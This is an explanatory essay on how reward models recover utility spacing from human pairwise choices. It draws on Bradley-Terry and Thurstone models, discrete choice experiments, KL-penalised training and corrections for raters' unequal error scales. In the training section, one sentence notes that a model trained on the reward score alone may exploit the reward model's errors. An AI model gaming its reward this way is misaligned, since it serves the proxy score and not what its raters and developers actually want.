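# Recovering utility scales from human comparisons for reward modelling

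## Choices, utilities and reward models

A rater, meaning a person whose comparisons serve as data, compares the same two chatbot answers on ten occasions and chooses the first answer seven times. The rater probably prefers the first answer, though someone tossing a coin would choose it seven or more times about 17% of the time. It is much less obvious whether the count also indicates how much better the first answer is, and so whether the gap is bigger in another pair whose first answer wins nine times in ten.

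Two fields depend on being able to recover utilities from people's choices. Economists and market researchers run discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly among options with varied attributes (such as bus trips that differ in price and duration), and estimate from the choices what each attribute is worth. AI developers train reward models, which learn from human judgements to give an AI system's output a numerical score that guides the system's further training. Both groups use a statistical model of people's errors to turn how often people choose each option into values. Koyejo points out in the lecture slides *Human Preference Models* that "utility" in a choice model is "reward" in machine learning.

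### From frequencies to a scale

Utility, written u, is a number that represents how much a person values an option. An ordinal scale only ranks the options. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful, so the step from c up to b can be twice the step from b up to a. The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the ratio between two days' rises in temperature is the same on both scales. Setting the zero or the unit requires an anchor, which is a reference such as a sum of money or a stated threshold.

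In a random utility model, a rater picks the option with the higher sum of utility and random error. The error covers whatever varies between occasions, such as the rater's attention, mood or which paragraph they focused on. Its spread is the error scale, written s, and a large s means inconsistent choices. The inverse, 1/s, is the rater's consistency, which some papers call rationality, competence or inverse temperature.

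To get a formula one has to assume a shape for the errors. Suppose the two options' errors are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. Option a wins whenever the error in favour of b falls short of a's lead in utility, and the chance of that is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)) / s))

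This is the Bradley-Terry model with the error scale s written explicitly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it this way in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and note that the utilities can absorb s, which is why it rarely appears in papers on reward models. Replacing the Gumbel errors with normal errors gives Thurstone's older model, from 1920s psychology.

If a choice has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which under Bradley-Terry equals (u(a) − u(b))/s. Taking seven in ten at face value gives log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the first answer is better by 0.85 error scales. The frequency shows only this ratio, since a utility difference of 0.85 with an error scale of 1 produces seven in ten, and so does a difference of 8.5 with an error scale of 10. We therefore can't tell from the frequency whether a rater cares a great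 deal but judges sloppily, or barely cares but judges precisely. Adding the same amount to both utilities also leaves the frequency unchanged. As Koyejo notes, analysts commonly set the unit by standardising the variance of the errors, a convention that the choices themselves don't establish.

For one rater whose error scale stays the same across pairs, the ratio is still enough to build a cardinal scale. Say the rater also picks b over a third answer c nine times in ten. The log-odds of b over c are then 2.20, so the step from c to b is 2.6 times the step from b to a, whatever the value of s. Under the model, the log-odds of a over c should be the sum of the two, about 3.04, so a should beat c around 95% of the time. Further comparisons could prove this prediction wrong.

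A rater's errors provide the information about how much more they value one option than another. If a rater never erred, they would choose a over b every time and b over c every time, and an analyst would learn only the order. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons with logistic errors reveal cardinal information about the reward, while error-free comparisons reveal only ordinal information. They warn that this result depends very heavily on the precise structure of the errors, and that many other kinds of error don't reveal cardinal information.

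### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the modelled probability that a rater would choose the first is 1/(1+exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. A score gap of 2 in favour of the chosen answer gives a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 2.13. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes this as ordinary binary classification with the preferred answer as the positive class.

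The rater described at the beginning made seven choices one way and three the other. The average loss is lowest where the model's probability equals 0.7, which means a reward gap of 0.85. The reward gap therefore estimates the log-odds, which are the utility difference divided by the error scale s. The training formula omits s, which in effect sets it to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) surveys statistical work showing that this kind of fit recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, but those parameters are utilities already divided by s.

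Real datasets look different from ten repetitions by one person. Sun and colleagues contrast a chatbot leaderboard, with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with reward modelling, where raters typically compare a given answer with another just once. A single choice doesn't give a frequency, so the network has to infer one from the choices that raters made on similar pairs. Those choices come from many raters, who can differ both in how noisily they choose (their error scales) and in what they value (taste differences). The standard procedure ignores both and makes a pooled fit, which means fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons as if they came from one person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the absence of rater effects among the method's assumptions and acknowledges that these assumptions often fail in practice. Even so, almost everyone trains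 on pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback.

The second stage uses the scores to train the language model itself. An early version from OpenAI shows the parts clearly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four texts, since in early trials people had found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores. They collected about 5,000 such choices for tasks of style and 60,000 for summarising, fitted a reward model, and rescaled its output to mean 0 and variance 1. Then they trained the language model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

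average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π₀ is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

The usual reason for the penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives, is that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty because it preserves variety and, in their style tasks, kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked the raters to judge.

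This objective has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give it as

π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

For any two answers to the same prompt, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ). This factor is exponential in the reward difference, so the size of the difference matters a lot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that solves the formula for the reward instead of training a separate reward model. It treats λ ln(π/π₀) as the reward, up to a term for each prompt that cancels when answers are compared. The shortcut uses the same Bradley-Terry scale.

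### When the spacing of rewards matters

The spacing between scores doesn't matter for some uses. If a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the scores only need to be in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, one that stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order, and that Bradley-Terry is therefore optional. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues show that in training without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

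The argument does not apply to other uses. Scoring a bad, a middling and a good answer as 0, 1 and 4 gives the same order as scoring them 0, 3 and 4.

| Use of the scores | Scores 0, 1, 4 | Scores 0, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer to one prompt | Good answer | Good answer |
| Improve one prompt from bad to middling, or another from middling to good | Middling to good (3 against 1) | Bad to middling (3 against 1) |
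| Middling answer for certain, or an even chance of bad and good | The gamble (2 against 1) | The certain answer (3 against 2) |
| Penalised training, λ = 1, equal starting probabilities | 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.6% | 1.3%, 26.5%, 72.1% |

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, focus on trade-offs across prompts. In their example, one model removes a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, worth 100, while another improves the style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although its gains total only 0.4. They prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred feasible model for every possible set of preferences. The exact solution above treats each prompt separately, as if training could change one answer without affecting the others, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt.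 In one training run by direct preference optimisation, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples, and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. Loss is only a proxy for quality, but this suggests that training makes such trade-offs whether or not anybody has decided how to weigh them. To weigh them, a developer adds up differences within prompts, so each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share the same unit.

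Choosing between gambles requires the same information. A language model samples its answers, so a developer may well have to choose between a model whose answers are consistently middling and one whose answers are excellent half the time and useless the other half. Skalse and colleagues note that ordinal information is insufficient in environments that involve chance. They also use von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result that a person's choices between gambles determine the utility scale except for its zero and unit.

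*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence for the penalised objective. It begins with an example in which raters prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would notice little difference between the two, yet with λ = 1 the raw Bradley-Terry scores make training favour the second by a factor of 10. A transformation that compresses the top of the scale but preserves the ranking reduces that factor to 1.01. Wang and colleagues then trained small language models on both the raw and the transformed scores, for helpfulness and for harmlessness, over a range of penalty strengths. At comparable distances from the starting model, the transformed scores gave higher win rates. Other AI models judged the answers, so the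 results are stronger evidence that spacing changes the trained model than that people would like the change.

Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the spacing between rewards but not the trained model, provided λ is also multiplied by 10. Developers tune λ anyway, and in some runs Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it automatically until the model reached a chosen distance from its starting point. An unknown error scale is therefore harmless if it is the same for every comparison. But if a rater's error scale is twice as large for medical answers as for spelling, differences in reward between medical answers shrink by half relative to those for spelling, and no value of λ corrects this.

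Researchers hold four positions on whether inconsistent human choices can supply the spacing that such training uses. The first takes the scale directly from the choices, assuming that the utility a person derives from one item over another is a function of how often they choose it in repeated choices. Koyejo states this assumption explicitly. The second estimates each rater's consistency and removes that rater's error before combining the comparisons, as do several baseline models in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). Third, Whitfill and Slocum want raters to state the strength of their preference directly, as a sum of money they would pay for the better answer. Fourth, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, aim only to recover the order of the population's average utilities.

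## The case that choice frequencies yield a value scale

According to the first position, a developer with enough choice data already has the value scale and needn't ask raters how strongly they feel or correct their errors. Psychologists scaled handwriting this way in the 1920s, economists made the method a standard tool in the 1970s, and the formula was later adopted in reward modelling. The argument assumes that if a person picks A over B exactly as often as B over C, then B lies halfway between A and C in value. This assumption is more than a convention, because further choices can contradict its implications.

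### Thurstone's normal errors

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, begins with an observer who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens and doesn't always give the same verdict. He supposes that each specimen produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a typical value S, with a standard deviation σ that is larger for ambiguous specimens. Each time, the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression.

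If the impressions follow normal distributions, so does their difference. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The observer picks the first specimen whenever the difference is positive, so the proportion of such choices, p, shows how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Call that number x. A table of the normal curve gives x = 0.61 for p = 0.73. Thurstone's law is then

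S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

This has too many unknowns to be useful as it stands, because every new pair could bring its own correlation. Thurstone therefore holds r constant and counts. With n specimens there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each giving one equation, and 2n − 1 unknowns, so five specimens (ten equations, nine unknowns) are the fewest that work. He then simplifies in stages. In the last of them, Case V, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and every specimen has the same standard deviation. Writing u for S and s for the shared standard deviation, which is the error scale, the law shrinks to

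u(a) − u(b) = 1.4142 x s

Under Thurstone's Case V, which assumes that every option's error has the same standard deviation, a choice frequency of 0.73 means that two options' values differ by 0.87 of that standard deviation. Thurstone offered Case V for rather coarse work and warned against assuming equal standard deviations without an experimental test.

For a single observer, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the scale's definition, not as an assumption. No scale of excellence exists beforehand on which to test whether the observer's impressions are normally distributed, so he defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes them so. This definition fails if the spacing derived from one specimen's fluctuations disagrees with the spacing derived from another's. Thurstone argued that only one shape of distribution could make all the spacings agree, and he thought that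 demonstrating which shape it was might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement.

### Luce's rule and extreme-value errors

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reached a different formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property that economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose someone chooses among a, b and c. As a matter of arithmetic,

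P(a)/P(b) × P(b)/P(c) = P(a)/P(c)

Luce's assumption lets us replace each ratio with the odds from the corresponding two-way choice. The odds of a over c then equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. We can pick any option as a benchmark, give it the value 1, and give every other option a value v equal to its odds against the benchmark. The probability of choosing a over b is then v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). Setting v = exp(u/s) gives the Bradley-Terry model.

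The economist Daniel McFadden connected this rule to random utility in 1974. The errors that produce it are extreme-value errors, the lopsided Gumbel curve of the previous section, and the derivation is short. Set s = 1 and write d for u(a) − u(b). A Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), and its density at x is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). If a's error happens to be x, then a wins provided that b's error is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) e^(−d)). Multiplying this by the density, adding up over all x and substituting t = e^(−x) gives

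P(a over b) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

*Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, adds that McFadden also proved a converse. If Luce's axioms and a technical condition hold, the errors must have this distribution, which the slides call by an older name, Weibull.

Researchers moved to Gumbel errors largely for convenience. According to Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, normal errors held the field back because they give no closed formula for choice probabilities when a person chooses among more than two options. With Gumbel errors, the probability of choosing a is exp(u(a)/s) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. This is easy to compute, and the Gumbel curve closely resembles the normal.

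The value scale depends on Luce's assumption. McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, call it a potentially important drawback of the most widely used choice model and devised tests for it. One test refits the model with some of the options left out and checks whether the estimates change. The assumption is known to fail when options closely resemble each other, like the red and blue buses in Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model*. Raters who compare two answers at a time never choose from a larger set, so the only part of Luce's assumption a reward model needs is that log-odds add up from pair to pair.

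### A prediction that choices can refute

If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the log-odds of those choices are 1.0 and 2.0. Their sum, 3.0, predicts that the rater will pick A over C 95% of the time.

The first two frequencies do not guarantee the third. If the rater picked A over C only 80% of the time, the log-odds would be 1.4, and the distance from C to A would be shorter than the distance from C to B, even though B lies between them. No three utilities with a shared error scale could produce those frequencies.

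The number of such checks grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine free utilities because one option is fixed at zero. That leaves 36 frequencies that the fit could get wrong. A defender of the position would say that a scale that passes 36 tests should be taken seriously, just as we have more reason to trust a thermometer when it agrees with others.

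With normal errors, the same two frequencies give gaps of 0.61 and 1.17, so the lower gap is 1.9 times the upper one instead of 2.0. The predicted frequency of choosing A over C is 0.96, compared with 0.95 under the logistic formula. At ordinary frequencies, then, the spacing barely depends on which curve an analyst assumes, which also makes it hard to tell the curves apart from a single triple of options.

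### Spacing without an assumed error distribution

Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, showed that with enough options the analyst needn't assume a curve at all. His quadruple condition applies to any four options:

if P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d)

If choice frequencies rise with utility differences, the condition follows because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Debreu's theorem gives a converse. Suppose that the condition holds for every set of four options, that the two probabilities in each pair sum to 1, and that the options are plentiful enough that every intermediate frequency occurs. Then there are utilities for which a higher frequency always goes with a larger difference, and they are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. These utilities form a cardinal scale, and the theorem does not assume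 any error distribution.

If a rater chooses option B over option A 60% of the time, we can call the gap between them one step. We can then extend the scale by finding an option C that the rater chooses over B 60% of the time, an option D chosen over C 60% of the time, and so on. Repeating the procedure with 55% would give smaller steps, which measure fractions of the original one. The quadruple condition tests the scale by requiring that C be chosen over A exactly as often as D is over B. Once the scale is built, the choice frequencies between options several steps apart trace out the error distribution. Obtaining the shape of that distribution as a result of the measurement is close to the demonstration Thurstone had hoped for.

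Thurstone's own work shows a limit of the theorem. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he considers three specimens, A, B and C, in order of increasing quality. The observer's impressions fluctuate more as quality rises, so the standard deviation for B is 1.5 times that for A, and the standard deviation for C is 1.5 times that for B. B lies one unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. The observer picks B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the second gap is larger.

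If this pattern continues upwards, with each gap and each standard deviation 1.5 times the one below, then how often one specimen is chosen over another depends only on how many rungs separate them. The quadruple condition holds perfectly, and Debreu's construction spaces the rungs evenly, while the gaps on Thurstone's scale keep widening. Both descriptions reproduce every choice frequency, so further pairwise choices could not decide between them. The condition establishes that there is a scale on which the errors are uniform, but calling it the value scale requires the assumption Koyejo states, that a utility difference is a function of choice frequency. Whether people's errors track how much a difference matters to them is a further, empirical question. Still, someone who rejects the even spacing needs evidence from outside the choices to justify a different one.

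With few options, there are too few intermediate steps to measure a large difference in value by adding up small ones, so its size has to be inferred from the assumed curve relating value differences to choice frequencies. The table uses the difference in value that corresponds to a choice frequency of 0.73 as the unit and shows how large other differences are.

| Frequency of choosing the better option | Gap with logistic errors | Gap with normal errors |
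|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The curves agree in the middle but differ in the tails. This matters for a reward model because penalised training multiplies the relative probability of the better answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. With λ = 1 and the same unit, a gap of 6.9 multiplies that probability by about 1,000, and a gap of 5.0 multiplies it by about 150. It is therefore sensible to avoid relying on near-unanimous pairs and to measure a large gap by adding up the smaller gaps between intermediate options.

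### A small discrete choice experiment

Economists usually measure the attributes of options rather than each option separately, and the same approach makes reward modelling possible.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what travellers would pay for a quicker bus. She picks three attributes: the fare ($1, $2 or $3), the journey time (20, 40 or 60 minutes) and whether a seat is guaranteed. These make 18 possible trips and 153 possible pairs of trips. She selects a few dozen pairs so that the attributes vary independently. Each question, or choice set, shows a respondent two trips and usually a realistic alternative, such as keeping their current journey. Each person answers perhaps ten questions.

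The model makes the utility of a trip a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random error. Estimation finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model. Suppose the estimated weights are −0.50 per dollar, −0.05 per minute and +0.40 for a seat. Relative to a 20-minute trip for $3 without a seat, a 60-minute trip for $1 with a seat gains 1.0 from the lower fare and 0.4 from the seat but loses 2.0 from the extra time. Its utility is therefore 0.6 lower, so the model predicts that people choosing between the two will take the faster trip about 65% of the time, whether or not anyone in the data was offered that pair.

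If a seat is worth more on a long journey than on a short one, a simple sum misses the difference, and the researcher may not be able to detect this from a small set of trips. Louviere and colleagues warn that such sums can give very different valuations from a correct model with interactions. In *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, Breitmoser (2021) shows that when a person chooses every option with some positive probability, the standard formula holds if and only if four conditions are met: Luce's independence, translation invariance, presentation independence and context independence.

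Each estimated coefficient is really a true weight divided by the error scale. A second group of travellers with identical values but twice the error scale would produce coefficients of −0.25, −0.025 and +0.20, and the fast trip would win only 57% of the time. Louviere and colleagues therefore advise great caution in comparing raw coefficients between groups, since less consistent people look as if they care less about everything. But dividing one coefficient by another removes the problem:

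(β_time / s) / (β_fare / s) = β_time / β_fare

Both groups value a minute at 10 cents and a seat at 80 cents. These amounts are the travellers' willingness to pay, given by the ratio of each attribute's coefficient to the fare coefficient. Because the fare is in dollars, utility can also be measured in dollars, a unit that doesn't depend on anyone's errors.

This partly answers a complaint from Jonas, a statistician who reviewed valuation methods on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that discrete choice models cannot properly measure the scale of preferences, and he favours asking people how many times worse it would be to lose an arm than a leg. He is right that choices alone never reveal an absolute unit, but a price attribute provides one. Answering his question also takes more than a cardinal scale, because "ten times worse" has meaning only once everyone agrees on what counts as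 zero.

The error scale cancels only for small changes in an attribute when the model is a simple sum. Louviere and colleagues point out that other measures of willingness to pay, especially for a whole good, do depend on it. For example, adding a second bus that is as attractive as the first benefits a traveller because she can take whichever appeals to her more on a given day. With Gumbel errors, the average gain is s × ln 2, which is 1.39 dollars for the first group and 2.77 for the noisier one. The errors could reflect changing circumstances, such as rain or a late meeting, or slips of attention, and the choices would look the same. The noisier group really does gain more from having the choice only if the errors reflect changing circumstances.

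Louviere and colleagues describe a test that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa devised in 1990 to check whether survey choices reflect the same values as real ones. If people have the same values in both settings and differ only in how noisily they choose, the coefficients estimated from survey choices should be proportional to those estimated from real choices, with the same factor for every attribute. Data on travel between Dutch cities did not contradict this. Researchers have since repeated the test dozens of times, and Louviere and colleagues, who advocate the method, report that proportionality often holds to a close first approximation. Failing to find a contradiction is weaker than confirming a theory, but the result would be hard to explain if the coefficients were only artefacts of the questionnaire.

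In Access Magazine, McFadden recounts an earlier success. Before the BART rail system opened, he fitted his model to San Francisco area commuters' choices and used it to forecast the share who would take the train. The forecast and actual shares were both a little over 6%. This is impressive evidence for the formula but weaker evidence for the value scale, because predicting shares requires only utilities divided by the error scale. A forecaster can get those right without knowing whether the gaps between them measure how much people care.

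### From bus trips to texts

A reward model is a discrete choice experiment in which a language model supplies the attributes. Each answer has an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, where a travel option would have a fare and a journey time. Sun and colleagues trace the approach to Springall, who in 1973 made each competitor's strength in a Bradley-Terry model a weighted sum of its known characteristics. Reward modelling replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn interactions that nobody specified.

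One objection is that raters usually label each pair only once, which leaves no frequencies to start from. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for each of N texts would take on the order of N ln N comparisons. For 100,000 texts that is about a million, whereas a typical dataset with that many texts has 50,000 comparisons.

The reply is that nobody estimates a separate score for every text, just as the bus researcher doesn't estimate a separate utility for each of her 18 trips. She estimates three coefficients from the choices about all the trips. A reward model can likewise learn from similar pairs instead of repeated labels for one pair. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each labelled once, in which one answer is correct but curt and the other is friendly but wrong. If raters choose the correct answer in 73 of them, a network that recognises the shared features learns a frequency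 of 0.73 and assigns a reward gap of 1.0 to every pair.

This substitution requires that pairs which look alike to the network have the same utility gap. Suppose that in half of the 100 pairs the mistake is trivial and raters split evenly, while in the other half it is serious and 96% choose the correct answer. The overall frequency is still 0.73. The true gaps are 0 and 3.2, with an average of 1.6, but the network assigns every pair a gap of 1.0. The estimate is too low because the network fits the log-odds of the average frequency, which here are smaller than the average of the log-odds. Unnoticed differences between pairs thus act like extra error that pulls the estimated gap towards zero. With one label per pair, the mixture can't be detected from the labels alone. A network could detect it only if its features separated trivial from serious mistakes, so a defender of the position has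 to assume that the embeddings capture this difference.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, so that texts with similar embeddings have similar value, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the number of embedding dimensions grows, and language models use embeddings with thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that sparse labels don't in principle prevent recovery of the reward, but not that a dataset of ordinary size is large enough.

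Sun and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons between texts that are fairly close in reward, because a small error in a fitted probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large in the reward gap. This multiplier is about 5 at p = 0.73 and 1,000 at p = 0.999.

The paper also recommends comparing answers to different prompts, partly because the gaps in utility are larger on average and raters make fewer mistakes. In its model, raters get about 67% of labels right when the standard deviation of the answers' utilities equals the error scale, and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. The two recommendations conflict because easy comparisons are good for learning the order of answers, while hard ones are good for learning the spacing. Someone who holds the first position wants the spacing, and so should prefer hard comparisons. Comparisons across prompts could still help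 if the answers are close in value, because they tie the scores for different prompts to a common zero.

The frequencies also mean something different in a reward model than they did for Thurstone's observer. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each text has one fixed utility, and each rater judges without randomness but with a personal bias for or against each text. The randomness comes from drawing the rater, so a frequency of 0.73 means that 73% of raters prefer the first answer, not that one rater prefers it 73% of the time. The derivation also requires the difference between a rater's two biases to follow the same logistic distribution for every pair of texts.

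In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone himself applied Case V to a group of people who each judged a pair only once. He was more careful about this than many of his successors. For one observer, the normal curve was part of his definition of the scale, but for a group he conceded that it was an assumption, and one he was less sure of for handwriting than for lifted weights. He considered it safe so long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. A pooled fit relies on that condition and on the raters' errors having the same spread.

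## The case that each rater's error can be estimated and removed

Defenders of the second position estimate each rater's error scale and correct for it, so they don't have to assume that every rater's errors have the same spread. They instead assume that all raters value the options alike and differ only in how noisily they choose. Economists developed the method to compare groups of survey respondents, and machine learning researchers later applied it to individual raters.

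### Putting two groups on one scale

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out the economists' version of this correction in 1993 for logit models, which are choice models with Gumbel errors. Noisier choices shrink all of a group's coefficients together, which can be mistaken for a difference in values, and their method corrects for this shrinkage.

Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, explain that researchers can estimate the ratio between two datasets' error scales, even though they can't estimate either scale from its own dataset. For the two groups of bus travellers in the previous section, plotting the noisier group's three coefficients against the other group's gives points on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.5. This slope is the noisier group's consistency as a fraction of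 the other group's, so doubling the noisier group's coefficients puts both groups on one scale.

Real estimates from two groups are never exactly proportional, so the analyst needs a test. She first fits a separate model to each group, which takes six coefficients in total. Then she fits both groups together, requiring the second group's coefficients to be a common multiple of the first group's, which takes three weights and one multiple. The joint fit will be somewhat worse. If twice the drop in log-likelihood exceeds 5.99, the 5% threshold of a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, a difference in error cannot fully explain how the groups differ. With K attributes there are K − 1 degrees of freedom, so the test gets stricter as attributes are added.

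Hensher and colleagues reviewed published studies that reported differences in values, and concluded that many of these were most likely differences in error. For the Dutch intercity data mentioned earlier, they report that the survey answers were 0.27 times as consistent as real journeys. Consistency is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so the standard deviation was nearly four times as large in the survey, and the variance was about 14 times as large. Hensher and colleagues mistakenly give the increase in variance as about four times.

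The ratio always has a best-fitting value, even when differences in error explain little. Hensher and Louviere (1998), in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, modelled the real and hypothetical choices of commuters in six Australian cities. The coefficient from real choices was 0.86 times the one from hypothetical choices for cost, 0.13 times for time on public transport, and 2.0 times for time getting to and from the stop. If the two sets of choices differed only in error, these three ratios would be equal. Some of the estimates were imprecise, which explains part of the spread, but the rescaling still returned a single best ratio of 0.475. An estimated ratio therefore isn't evidence of shared values unless the coefficients also pass the proportionality test.

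The test can also be too easy to pass. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one sample had definite preferences and the other chose at random. They found that an analyst who let the error scale differ between the samples could wrongly conclude that both had the same preferences. This is because a group that chooses at random has coefficients near zero, which match any set of weights multiplied by a scale factor near zero. They recommend publishing every group's scale factor along with its rescaled coefficients, so that readers can see when preferences attributed to both groups come almost entirely from one of them.

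### Letting the error scale depend on the person

The heteroscedastic logit model ("heteroscedastic" means having unequal error variances) extends the idea beyond two groups. It keeps one set of weights for everybody but makes each person's consistency depend on recorded traits:

consistency of person i = exp(γ × zᵢ)

Here z could be 1 for people who rushed through the questionnaire and 0 for everyone else. An estimate of γ = −0.69 would then mean that rushing halves a person's consistency, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. The exponential keeps consistency positive. Hole's program for fitting the model, *CLOGITHET*, requires the traits to belong to the decision-maker, not the options. In *Small-sample properties of tests for heteroscedasticity in the conditional logit model*, Hole (2006) compared several tests of whether error variance differs and found that the likelihood ratio test and one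 version of the Wald test worked well in moderately sized samples.

*Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* applied the correction to a survey in Peru, in which 983 people each completed 34 comparisons of health states that varied in problems such as pain or difficulty with usual activities. Allowing unequal error variances lowered the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, from 38,982 to 38,384. All 20 quality-of-life coefficients then had the expected sign, whereas the plain logit had given two of them the wrong sign, as if a worse state were better. The order of the coefficients by size hardly changed. Ignoring unequal errors had evidently distorted some of the estimates, though the better fit doesn't prove that the new spacing is right.

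### How a pooled fit compresses the spacing

Suppose a hasty rater has a consistency of 1, a careful rater has a consistency of 3, and both judge two pairs of answers whose utility gaps are 1.0 and 0.5. The hasty rater's log-odds are 1 and 0.5, and the careful rater's are 3 and 1.5. From either rater's log-odds, we can infer that the first gap is twice the second. The careful rater's log-odds are three times the hasty rater's on both pairs, so we can also infer the raters' relative error from their choices.

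A pooled fit sees only the average frequencies. The table adds a third pair with a much larger gap.

| True utility gap | Hasty rater picks the better answer | Careful rater picks the better answer | Average | Pooled log-odds | Pooled log-odds per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.842 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.9999 | 0.976 | 3.72 | 1.24 |

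Pooling preserves the order but lowers the ratio between the gaps of 1.0 and 0.5 from 2 to 1.77. When two answers are close in value, both raters make mistakes, and the pooled scale behaves as if there were one rater with a consistency of nearly 2. When the answers are far apart, almost all the mistakes come from the hasty rater, so the pooled scale grows at nearly the hasty rater's rate and large gaps shrink relative to small ones.

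Tuning the penalty λ can't fix this. Suppose a developer chooses λ so that a utility gap of 0.5 has the same effect on training as it would with the true utilities and λ = 1. A gap of 3.0 should multiply the relative probability of the better answer by 20, but with the pooled scores the factor is only 7.

The mixture does have a visible effect on the data. If a leads b by 1.0 and b leads c by 0.5, the two pooled log-odds add up to 2.62, which predicts that a beats c 93% of the time, but the raters' actual average is 90%. This failure of additivity could have other causes, so it shows that something is wrong with the pooled model but not that unequal errors are to blame.

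Averaging the two raters' log-odds instead of their frequencies would preserve the spacing, since the averages are 2 and 1. But that requires a separate frequency for each rater on each pair, and in a typical reward modelling dataset a rater sees a pair only once. Researchers therefore estimate the utilities and each rater's consistency together from all the choices.
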